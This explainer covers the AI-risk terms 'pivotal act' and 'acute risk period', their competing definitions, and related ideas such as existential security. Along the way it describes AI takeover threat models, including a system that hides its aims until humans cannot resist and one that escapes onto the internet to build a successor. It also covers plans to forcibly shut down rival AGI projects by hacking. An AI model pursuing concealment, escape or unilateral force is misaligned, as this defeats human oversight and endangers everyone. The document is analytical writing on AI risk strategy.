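# Pivotal acts and the acute risk period: what the terms mean and how they relate to singletons and decisive strategic advantage

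## The problem the two terms were made to describe

In discussions of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is a deliberate action that durably improves the strategic situation, in the standard case by ending the danger that somebody builds an AI that destroys the world. Such an act would end the acute risk period, the time during which some group may build that AI at any moment and nothing reliably prevents it. Both terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They are closely related to two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a set of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and a *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

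Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short, because an AGI could do AI research, including research on its own successors. Yudkowsky also sees no reason for progress to stall at the human level. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his essay arguing that the technology is likely to kill everyone, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from any human games.

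Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend, so that it does not act against human interests. This takes work because a very capable system can in principle pursue any goal, a thesis known as orthogonality. Systems with quite different goals also have reason to take the same intermediate steps, which is called instrumental convergence. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would benefit from gathering resources, improving itself and hiding its aims until people could no longer resist, and it could use the atoms in human bodies without hating anyone. Yudkowsky also claims that nobody yet has methods that would reliably aim a smarter-than-human system at a chosen goal. He sets a very low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that carried out a world-changing engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion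 people, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors.

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. In *Pivotal act*, the Arbital reference page that introduced the term, Yudkowsky describes a disaster that isn't existential because humanity recovers. Robotic cars malfunction all at once and run over pedestrians, and humanity "buries its dead, picks itself up, and moves on." If an AI turned everything within reach into paperclips, nobody would be left to recover. Engineers have made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes, but that method can't work when a failure kills everyone who could study it.

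### The later builder

Suppose one group builds an AGI that does what its designers intend. Every other group that could have built an unsafe AGI still can. They may skip the tests, misread them, or not believe in the danger. The first group's care cannot protect even its own staff, because an unsafe AGI built elsewhere would kill them along with everyone else. Both terms rest on this premise that one project's success does not make the world safe.

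Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the problem, in points 3 to 5 of *AGI Ruin*, starts from the lack of second chances. Developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but at some level of capability, he argues, an unaligned system kills everybody on Earth. A system might reach that level by being smart enough to design self-replicating molecular machines and to pay an unwitting person to mix the ingredients. Or it might get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. Humanity has to get alignment right the first time it runs a system at that level, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, because ordinary science would find out which ideas work if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

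There may not be a hundred years because of the later builders. The chips that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing what they learn, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build a world-destroying AGI. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He doesn't derive those figures in the essay, and in other passages a rival catches up in six months, or an open-source project in a year, so the figures are best read as rough guesses. The argument requires only that the number of capable groups grow faster than the world's ability to make every one of them careful. On Yudkowsky's account, an agreement among all the big developers to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole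 Earth.

The total risk grows with the number of groups. If each of six groups had an independent 10% risk of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it would be $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%. With twenty groups it would be about 88%. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their failures would tend to be correlated, which would lower the total somewhat. But the total can't fall below the risk from the most careless group alone, and caution by the leading group reduces only that group's own risk.

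Building only systems too weak to be dangerous would not solve the problem, because other groups could still build a harmful one. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research, the essay's standing example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. He has called this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. To change the outcome, a safe project has to affect what the other groups can do while few of them have AGI, which is what a pivotal act is meant to do.

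The later builder might also get the AI by stealing it. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he said that if a laboratory produced a very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Theft could shrink Yudkowsky's two years to almost nothing, so a laboratory that waits may lose its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company trains an AI that can replace its human researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model.

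Critics dispute the premise. One, commenting on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expected developers to take up parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better. That would make later builders less dangerous than the argument assumes, though the critic did not claim that this incentive would be enough.

### Where the vocabulary came from

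MIRI began with nearly the opposite outlook. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment, according to MIRI's strategy update (2024).

"Pivotal act" dates from 2015, when Yudkowsky wrote it up on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. It has been a guarded term from the start, meaning that its users ask others not to stretch its definition, because they expect people to be tempted to. "Pivotal" at first covered disasters as well as rescues, which left researchers with no crisp way to talk about winning moves in particular. By late 2021, according to Arbital, they were using the word only for good events. In older texts, a "pivotal" event may be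 a disaster, including the end of the world.

"Acute risk period" comes from a different source, a December fundraising post by MIRI (2017). In a section on strategy, MIRI works backwards from a good long-run future to what would have to happen first, including an end to the acute risk period. MIRI does not use the phrase "pivotal act" there, but writes of a "risk-mitigating technology" that somebody would use to end the period. The two terms therefore began separately, one for a kind of action and one for a stretch of time, and they fit together because they were made to describe the same problem.

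For some years, few people outside MIRI's circle used either term. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* includes one forum member's recollection of how that changed. The member first heard "pivotal act" discussed in 2020, and the term spread rapidly after the release of the late 2021 MIRI conversations, written dialogues between MIRI staff and others working on AI risk. By this account, most newcomers picked up the meaning from context and never read the Arbital page. Some came to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, the kind of stretching the guard was meant to prevent. This is one person's memory, but it would explain why so much of the later argument about pivotal acts is about what the words mean.

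The idea of ending the acute risk period does not depend on the plan MIRI first attached to it. In 2017, MIRI's staff expected a project with a safe AGI to end the period. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median answer among most of MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. By the 2024 update, the staff had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but had found policymakers more receptive than they had expected. MIRI still wrote of "ending the acute risk period", but its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

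### The state of AI in December 2026

Many forecasts are now much shorter than that. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*. AI is also speeding up AI research. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote on 10 November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before that, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Judging by open-weight models, which anyone can download, potential later builders are close behind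 the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well as a publicly available proprietary model had 93 days earlier; for the best American one the gap was 177 days. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these gaps are far shorter than Yudkowsky's two years, although the laboratories' private models may be further ahead, and a lag in test scores is only a rough guide to a lag in the ability to do harm. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, opened a public lecture in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. A week later Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year alone was nearer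 10% than 1%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for such a rapid takeoff is still thin. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a runaway acceleration of its own development within three years, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

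## What counts as a pivotal act: the definitions compared

At least five definitions of "pivotal act" are in use, and people who disagree about whether pivotal acts are a good idea often use different ones. For example, the destruction of the world counts as pivotal under one definition but is what a pivotal act prevents under another.

### From pivotal events to pivotal acts

According to Arbital, "pivotal" originally described any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. Such an event could settle whether humanity wins or loses, drastically change the probability of winning, or change the conditions that determine whether humanity wins. Winning here means getting a future that contains most of the value it could have had. The billion-year timescale excludes events that matter enormously to the people alive at the time but don't affect the final outcome,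 such as a cure for cancer.

Using one term for both rescues and disasters complicated ordinary questions. The answer to "Which pivotal act is easiest?" changes greatly if destroying the world counts, because that looks much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good events, but few people used it, and it still made rescues sound closely related to catastrophes. On 16 November 2021, an editor who rarely needed a term for both rewrote the page with Yudkowsky's agreement. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had published a long dialogue on alignment the day before, according to the dates in LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Pivotal Acts*.

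Since that edit, the page has defined a pivotal act as an action that will make a large *positive* difference a billion years later. Its opposite is an existential catastrophe, and "astronomically significant event" is the broader term that covers both. LessWrong's copy of the page has the same wording.

Arbital also has a second formulation, on which pivotal acts are good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". An act that raised humanity's chance of a good future from 10% to 90% would qualify under this formulation even if the bad future happened anyway, though it would fail the first because it made no positive difference a billion years later. The second formulation is more useful, since nobody choosing an action can check how things stand after a billion years. But Arbital doesn't specify how large the increase has to be. It only gives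 a comparison with a deck of cards, in which a shift from 10% to 90% counts and a shift from 50% to 51% does not.

### The narrower sense in *AGI Ruin*

In point 6 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, for a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". The groups that have AGI must carry it out while there are only one or a few of them, using an AGI powerful enough for the job.

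An act could improve humanity's prospects enormously without meeting this definition, if other people could still build the dangerous AGI afterwards. An act could also prevent the unaligned AGI without making a large positive difference a billion years later. A tyranny would do this if it permanently stopped all AI development and kept humanity from reaching most of its potential.

The wording of the essay has changed since 2022. Point 6 used to begin by stating that "we need" to align the performance of a pivotal act. In the version on MIRI's website, it begins "Success in AI alignment means" and refers to a "pivotal use" instead. In the 2022 text, point 7 was that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop every other AGI from destroying the world. On MIRI's website this is a "pivotal weak use". The revision is incomplete, because point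 11 still reads "There is no pivotal act this weak." Whatever the reason for the change, "use" fits the argument better, because people can perform an act without any AI and point 6 is about using an AGI.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

One of Arbital's examples separates the 2021 definition from the one in *AGI Ruin*. In it, an AI carries out instructions and can build molecular nanotechnology, but its designers have barred it from modelling human minds in great detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers, running their minds as software at 10,000 times normal speed.

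At that speed a researcher lives through about 27 years in a single day. If a rival laboratory is six months behind, each researcher has 5,000 years before the rival catches up, and the fifty together have 250,000 years of work. An ordinary project could in theory get the same total by hiring 500,000 people for those six months, but it would not get the same result, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and extra staff can't shorten the wait. This is why Arbital stresses that the uploads could do decades or centuries of *serial* research without being in a rush.

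Under the 2021 definition, uploading the fifty researchers is a pivotal act even though they would still have to solve alignment and might fail. The upload would take them out of a race at equal speed with everybody else and give them practically unlimited time to check their work, so their best strategy would change drastically. They would also be the only uploads in existence, so nobody else would be making the same kind of contribution. Arbital concludes that the upload could plausibly make the difference by itself between an AI that achieves nearly all possible value and one that achieves nearly none. This argument depends on the idea that an event can be pivotal by changing the conditions that decide a win, which the 2021 edit left out of the short definition.

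The upload is not a pivotal act under the *AGI Ruin* definition. Afterward, every rival still has the same chips, code and plans, and nothing stops any of them from building an unaligned AGI. If the uploaded researchers did solve alignment, somebody would still have to use the solution, and only that later step could prevent the others from destroying the world.

Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, tries to close this gap. Mayer's pivotal act has to take humanity out of the danger zone, which above all means preventing a misaligned AGI. But Mayer also accepts an act that starts a process very likely to end in prevention, and on that basis counts the upload of a single person. This upload is much more powerful than Arbital's, since it runs a million times faster than a human and can copy itself and rewrite its own brain. Its success is therefore easier to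 assume. If uploading Arbital's fifty researchers raised the chance of solving alignment from 10% to 60%, that would be a drastic improvement, but it would be a stretch to say that it prevented anything. There are also fewer than ten people Mayer would be really confident in uploading. Uploading the wrong person might be an existential catastrophe, and would still be "pivotal" in the original sense.

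Even people who want to protect the term have forgotten Arbital's example of the uploaded researchers. In 2024 Thomas Cederborg published a LessWrong post about an AI that shuts down all competing projects, and called it a pivotal act AI in the title. A commenter cited Arbital and objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another reader pointed out that the uploaded researchers might not have ample time either, and the first commenter agreed. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because a pivotal act has to be good and the post left open whether launching the AI was a good idea.

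### Looser uses

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asked how people could safely use a powerful language model that predicts what they would observe under conditions they specify. They use "performing a pivotal act" to mean substantially decreasing the overall existential risk from AI, and their first example is having the model produce safety research. They also suggest using a prediction that a planned AGI would ruin the world to persuade its creators not to deploy it, or selling inventions and spending the money on safety. Most of these would leave other groups just as able to build an unaligned AGI as before. Hubinger and colleagues also mention uploading, which Arbital treated as a model case, but find it somewhat unclear how one would then use it to reduce the risk. Hubinger began the research at MIRI before moving to the AI company Anthropic,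 so some people who use the loose sense have had contact with the original one.

In informal discussion, "pivotal act" often means a forceful strike by one group against the rest. AISafety.info's introductory page *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes the typical sense as a unilateral action that uses powerful AI and aims to reduce existential risk significantly, such as systematically destroying computing hardware. The page is not quite consistent, since it also says that a human attack on a single AI laboratory might count in typical use, and such an attack would not use AI. Because this sense defines the act by its aim, a strike that failed, or that only delayed one developer by a year, could count, whereas Yudkowsky's definitions require the act to work.

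In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against this kind of strike, describing the plan as using a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". By force Critch means any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. That includes hacking competitors and destroying their data, as well as flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns to get them shut down by legal means. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such a plan, so critics did not invent the popular sense. Critch usually specifies pivotal acts "of the form" of shutting down other projects, which leaves room for other forms, but a reader could easily miss the qualification.

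### What the guard was for

Arbital's page *guarded definition* sets out the rule that was supposed to prevent this drift. Under that rule, nobody should apply a guarded term to a new case unless the case clearly fits and the people who reserved the term agree. The page calls breaking the rule "an unusually strong discourtesy".

The page illustrates the rule with two imaginary researchers. Alice argues that people are part of nature, so choosing food in a supermarket is natural selection, and an evolutionary biology programme should fund her paper about it. Bob's group switches to the term "ecologically natural selection" to mean birds breeding in the wild and not people buying food. If Alice then argues that supermarket shopping is ecologically natural selection as well, Bob's group can no longer use the new term to make that distinction either.

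Arbital's case for defining "pivotal act" narrowly is also about funding. In its example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher would rather write about robotic vehicles putting truckers out of work, because they know how to finish that paper. So they argue that unemployment could slow economic growth, and that this could make countries more hostile to one another and an AI arms race harder to prevent. Every step is possible, and the effect on humanity's long-run future is probably not exactly zero, but the same is true of almost any paper. Arbital calls this a bait and switch: the danger of extinction attracts the money, and the researcher spends it on an ordinary problem. Nobody can put solid numbers on each project's impact, so funders and researchers need a rough category that excludes such arguments from the start.

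In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one reader said they had given up on the Arbital page partway through. The reader objected that a few people can't make something rude by declaring it rude, because that takes much wider social agreement and hardly anybody had heard of guarded terms. The reader was also 95% sure that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Feeling manipulated, the reader decided to keep using "pivotal act" the way other people did.

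Raemon, who wrote the post, conceded that the page steers its readers somewhat but thought the objection was an overreaction. The term exists only because Yudkowsky thought the concept was important, and people were discussing it only because he had brought it up, so Raemon found it strange to refuse to learn what he meant. Raemon added that Yudkowsky had been writing background reading for a field he hoped to build, on a website that never left its trial stage. Another participant suggested that the page politely ask people not to use the term in other ways, rather than call it discourteous.

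Both sides have a point, and the two points are compatible. Inventing a term gives nobody authority over how others use it, but anyone who wants to argue with Yudkowsky about pivotal acts has to know what he means by them. In practice, guarding the term has not worked very well. Some participants blamed the name, because it sounds like something a journalist might make up and people think they understand it at first sight. One proposed "gigayear benefit" instead, on the theory that nobody would want to borrow such a dull phrase. Another thought that all jargon drifts and that writers should just define a term when they first use it.

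### Which features are essential

An act is something that somebody does on purpose. Arbital refers to both "actions" and "good events", but an event can happen without anyone intending it. A commenter on Mayer's post imagined a misaligned AI that tries to take over the world, kills perhaps millions of people and narrowly fails. In the backlash, every major government bans further AI development and enforces the ban with military power. That might end the danger, but nobody would have set out to do so. Mayer answered that releasing such an AI on purpose would not be a pivotal act either, because the ban would probably not follow, and governments might instead decide that they could build AGI more carefully. The forum critic who expected developers to have an incentive to take up parts of alignment guessed that such a change would not count as deliberate either. If the danger faded this way,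 it would end without a pivotal act.

For Mayer, whether a plan is pivotal depends on what it would actually do in the world, so a good intention isn't enough, and the planner can be wrong about whether the plan is pivotal. If eating ten bananas in sixty seconds really did prevent a misaligned AGI, it would be a pivotal act.

AI is better understood as the means by which Yudkowsky expects a pivotal act to be carried out than as part of the term's meaning. AISafety.info reports that he meant the act to use AI, and in *AGI Ruin* it must. But the first entry on Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts is human intelligence enhancement, strong enough to make the best enhanced people significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people alive. The things a limited AGI might do are a separate entry. In *AGI Ruin*, the need for an AGI follows from Yudkowsky's argument that people can't stop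 every AGI project now, because their opponents are about as capable as they are, and so they need a system that can do things they can't. If that argument turned out to be wrong and a treaty stopped the projects, it would be odd to deny that the treaty was pivotal because no AI was used.

Critch's definition of a pivotal act requires that a single actor perform it. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes a much more secure internet, together with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any machine that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. Other writers don't require a single actor. Even *AGI Ruin* allows for "few or one", and Mayer counts the creation of a global institution that regulates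 AI effectively as a pivotal act. Arbital lists a similar case, a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies, as borderline.

Whether an act requires force is a separate question from how many actors carry it out. In reply to Critch, Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. A scheme carried out by many states could be as forceful as a strike by one company. One person might also succeed without any force. Mayer imagines an article so clear and so widely shared that everyone who might build a misaligned AGI by accident learns how not to. Its author would need only an internet connection, and the control that kept the world safe would be spread across the readers' brains. When a reader raised the point, Mayer acknowledged that this works only if none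 of them wants to build a misaligned AGI on purpose. Critch does not object to all force, and thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them.

The last question is whether a pivotal act has to be a single action. One of Mayer's commenters disliked the term because it suggests that it does. The commenter argued that if AI takes months or longer to become very powerful, people and AIs will probably reduce the risk through many smaller actions, and that talk of one decisive act sounds authoritarian and fantastical to anyone in politics. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that it is accurate to think in terms of a discrete action. They expect developers to get steadily better at using each new AI model for safety. Mayer replied to the commenter that any sequence of actions can be given a single name.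 If a plan is to do $X$, then $Y$, then $Z$, one can define $\omega = [X, Y, Z]$ and call $\omega$ the act. "Upload a human" is already shorthand for many steps spread over a long time.

The reply resolves the worry about timing, but if people may group any actions they like, everything humanity did in the twenty-first century could count as one pivotal act. Many steps form a single act only when somebody is actually carrying them out as part of a plan. A treaty that governments negotiate and then enforce for twenty years can therefore be a single act, while a thousand unconnected safety improvements can't, even if together they end the danger.

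A definition can therefore leave out AI, the number of actors, force and suddenness. As a working definition, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that durably changes the strategic situation for the better, in the standard case by ending the danger that someone builds unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky describes this case in *AGI Ruin*, but he also requires that an AGI do the work. Uploading the fifty researchers would be a pivotal act outside the standard case, because it would transform the situation without ending the danger. Research that improves the odds while the race continues as before is helpful but not pivotal. The table applies the definitions to seven cases, assuming that each turns out as described.

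| Case | Original sense | 2021 definition | *AGI Ruin* | Hubinger and colleagues | Popular sense | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaligned AI kills everyone | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| An AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times human speed | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| One laboratory uses its AGI to stop all unaligned AGI for good, and the future goes well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
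| Many governments achieve the same by treaty, without using AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-written safety research lowers the risk substantially, but the race goes on as before | Only if the drop is drastic | Only if the drop is drastic | No | Yes | No | No |
| People sabotage one laboratory and the others carry on | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| A rogue AI's failed takeover leads to a lasting worldwide ban that nobody had planned | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No |

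## The acute risk period and the stable period after it

MIRI used the phrase "acute risk period" in 2017 without defining it, though the idea is clear from context: if AGI has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades, people will have to respond under time pressure. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI staff member who rewrote Arbital's definition of a pivotal act, described the period more explicitly in 2022 as the time when somebody might destroy the world as soon as they work out how to build AGI, or as soon as the hardware is powerful enough.

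Bensinger wrote that somebody has to build an aligned AGI and carry out a pivotal act with it before the acute risk period can end. He was correcting a reader who thought the period would end once the theory of how to align AI was mature. He still thought that aligning an AGI well enough for a limited task was the main obstacle, and that humanity would have at least a 10% chance of surviving and flourishing if it could do that.

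### Whether bioweapons count

In November 2021 Bensinger had described the period more broadly, as one that ends when random people can no longer suddenly kill everyone "with AGI or bioweapons or what-have-you". MIRI's 2017 text supports either reading. It gives AGI as the reason for the time pressure but concludes that dealing with "acute existential risks", in the plural, has to come first.

The acute risk period ends at different times under the two descriptions. If governments agreed to stop all work on AGI and could enforce the agreement indefinitely, the period would be over if only AGI counts. If bioweapons count too, it would continue for as long as a small group could make a disease that kills everyone, and ending it would take controls on biology laboratories as well as on computer chips.

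AI also connects the two dangers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of capable AI "virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. An AI might be able to help design a pathogen but be far too weak to take over the world, so a halt that applied only to AGI could leave it in use. The narrower meaning of "acute risk period" is more useful because most of the argument about pivotal acts concerns AGI, but under that meaning the period can end while other acute dangers remain.

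### MIRI's reasoning, from the future backwards

MIRI worked back from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely bring it about, until it reached something people could do today. The first four steps are:

1. Humanity works out what the best possible long-run future is, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about. MIRI thinks that nobody can yet say much with confidence about what that future looks like.
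2. To do this, humanity needs a stable period in which the relevant people can gain the knowledge and abilities to reach sound conclusions. They might learn to reason better, for example, or solve alignment completely for AGI systems that act on their own.
3. A successful stable period requires an end to the acute risk period first, because people can't take their time while somebody may be about to destroy the world.
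4. To end the acute risk period, MIRI expects that people will need a risk-mitigating technology. It thought that several plausible future technologies could do the job.

The later steps are about how to get the technology, and MIRI's answer was a limited AGI.

MIRI called this sequence its "mainline" success scenario, meaning the most likely route to a good outcome if humanity reached one. Someone who expected a bad outcome could still make that claim. MIRI admitted to leaving out many subtleties, and thought that some less likely routes also deserved resources.

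The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. The first three would still hold if governments ended the acute risk period by treaty, the route MIRI now favours, using inspectors and the monitoring equipment they already have.

### Why there are two stages

MIRI separates the stages because it thinks irreversible decisions about the long-term future are likely to go catastrophically wrong if people make them under strong time pressure. For example, a company that has just built a superintelligence might believe a careless rival is three months behind. If it wanted to tell the superintelligence to create the best possible future, it would have three months to decide what "best" means, and a mistake might be permanent. If it could first remove the threat from the rival, it could leave that question for everyone else to decide later, when people understood it better.

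This is plausible, but MIRI stated it as an expectation and gave no historical cases. A possible case comes from Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), which criticises a similar two-stage plan and suggests that it may have been rational for the Allies to develop nuclear weapons to deny them to the Axis powers, despite the danger to humanity. The Allies made that decision under extreme time pressure, and eight decades later nobody has managed to undo it. But it has not led to an existential catastrophe, so it only partly supports MIRI. The argument still works with the weaker premise that people are likely to choose worse in three months than in thirty years.

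A more serious problem is that a pivotal act is itself a momentous and possibly irreversible decision made under time pressure. By MIRI's own reasoning, one should expect it to go badly. Stocker makes this point about nuclear war. Eliminating the risk completely might require a global government, or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to have a global government is the kind of question that people were supposed to settle later, when they had time to think. The same would be true of enhancing human intelligence to think better. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the more general objection that reducing existential risk and keeping options open constantly conflict, and that it may make no sense to divide humanity's strategy into two stages.

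MIRI's best reply is that some decisions settle more of the future than others. Somebody can stop others from building an unaligned AGI without knowing whether people should colonise other galaxies or what counts as a good life. Stopping them may be impossible to undo and still leave most of the future undecided. The distinction between the two stages therefore holds, but only as a matter of degree. The reply also gives a reason to prefer some ways of ending the acute risk period to others, because a halt that governments can lift later settles much less than permanent rule by whichever company built AGI first.

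The reader whom Bensinger corrected proposed skipping the first stage. Before anyone had AGI, researchers would work out how to make an AI discover what humanity would want on reflection and then pursue it. They would spread this knowledge widely, so that whoever built the first AGI would already know what to do with it. Bensinger replied that he could imagine endorsing this if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away. He thought it was more likely something like 8 or 25 years away, and that people would need decades of experience with working AGI systems before they could trust one with such a task. If he is right, something has to keep the world safe during those decades. Many forecasts from late 2026 leave only a few years for all of the theory, which makes the single-stage plan look even harder.

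### When the period begins and how anyone would know it had ended

The phrase "at any moment" suggests that the acute risk period begins when somebody first has the means to build an AI that could kill everyone. That date would be hard to identify. Developers don't always know what their models can do, and they keep some of the strongest ones private. An AI able to take over might also have reason to hide that ability. People might learn only from a catastrophe or a near miss that the period had begun.

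One could instead date the period from the first credible attempt, in which case it has already begun. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence. An attempt is easier to observe than a capability, but it is less closely tied to the danger, because a company can announce that it is building superintelligence long before it knows how.

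MIRI's usage implies that the acute risk period has already begun, because MIRI still wrote of ending it after it started calling for a halt before anyone has AGI. If the period began only with the first dangerous system, a successful halt would prevent the period rather than end it. It is simplest to follow MIRI and count the present as part of the period, without assuming that the danger is constant. The danger may be close to zero in the early years and very high once several groups have AGI.

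The end of the period is even harder to recognise, because it comes when nobody has the means to cause a catastrophe any more. Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, since humanity might just have been lucky. An announcement that a laboratory had solved alignment would not be enough, for the reason Bensinger gave. Better evidence would show whether anyone could still cause a catastrophe. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what people were using them for. Governments could test the inspectors by trying to hide a data centre from them. The results of such tests would also go out of date. If better algorithms let people build AGI with a tenth of the chips, inspectors who had reliably found every large data centre might miss smaller ones that had become dangerous.

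### The time of perils and existential security

The idea that humanity has to survive a dangerous stage of its history is older than the debate about AGI. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that intelligent creatures on many worlds might discover science and quickly invent devices that can alter their whole planet. Some civilisations would get through this "time of perils" by limiting what anyone may do, and others would perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history. He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period, partly because its descendants could spread to other planets.

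The philosopher Toby Ord calls this period the Precipice and dates it from 1945, the year of the first atomic bomb test. Stocker reports that Ord estimates the risk at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord said the danger arises because humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to make sure that it doesn't.

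The acute risk period is much narrower than the time of perils. It concerns one technology, or a few if bioweapons count, and it could be over within years. The time of perils also includes nuclear war and dangers from technologies that nobody has invented yet. If a pivotal act prevented unaligned AGI, the acute risk period would end, but the time of perils might well continue. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the usual reasons for expecting the time of perils to ever end are weak.

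Ord calls safety from all such dangers existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low." In Ord's account, getting there requires preserving humanity's potential, which is like putting out the latest fire, and then protecting it, which is like making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. Protecting it would include creating new norms and institutions that let humanity manage new risks from the start. *What is existential security*, a forum post that quotes Ord's book at length, explains why "stays low" is demanding. Even a small risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it remains the same every century. Ord therefore wants the risk to keep falling. If it began at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The post adds that a constant risk could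 also be acceptable if it were small enough for the total risk to remain low until the last stars die.

Ending the acute risk period mostly means stopping the immediate danger. The stable period that follows must be safe enough for people to finish their thinking, which might take decades. Existential security has to last for the whole future. A monitoring system that was certain to fail after 500 years could provide a stable period, but it would not provide existential security unless people used that time to build something better.

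### State risks and step risks

Nick Bostrom distinguishes the risk of being in a certain state from the risk of passing from one state to another. Camping under a cliff that sheds rocks is a state risk, because each extra night adds to the danger. Crossing a rickety bridge is a step risk, also called a transition risk, because the danger comes from the crossing, and waiting a week first doesn't add to it. *State vs. step risk*, another entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses asteroids as its example of a state risk. If nobody tries to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

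The same entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. This fits the case of one developer deciding when to switch on one superintelligence well. If nobody else can build one, the developer loses no safety by waiting, and may gain some by running more tests. But in the acute risk period, many groups could build one. Each group that goes ahead takes a step, and everybody else, like the campers, is exposed for as long as another group might be willing to try. For humanity as a whole, these possible steps together behave like a state risk.

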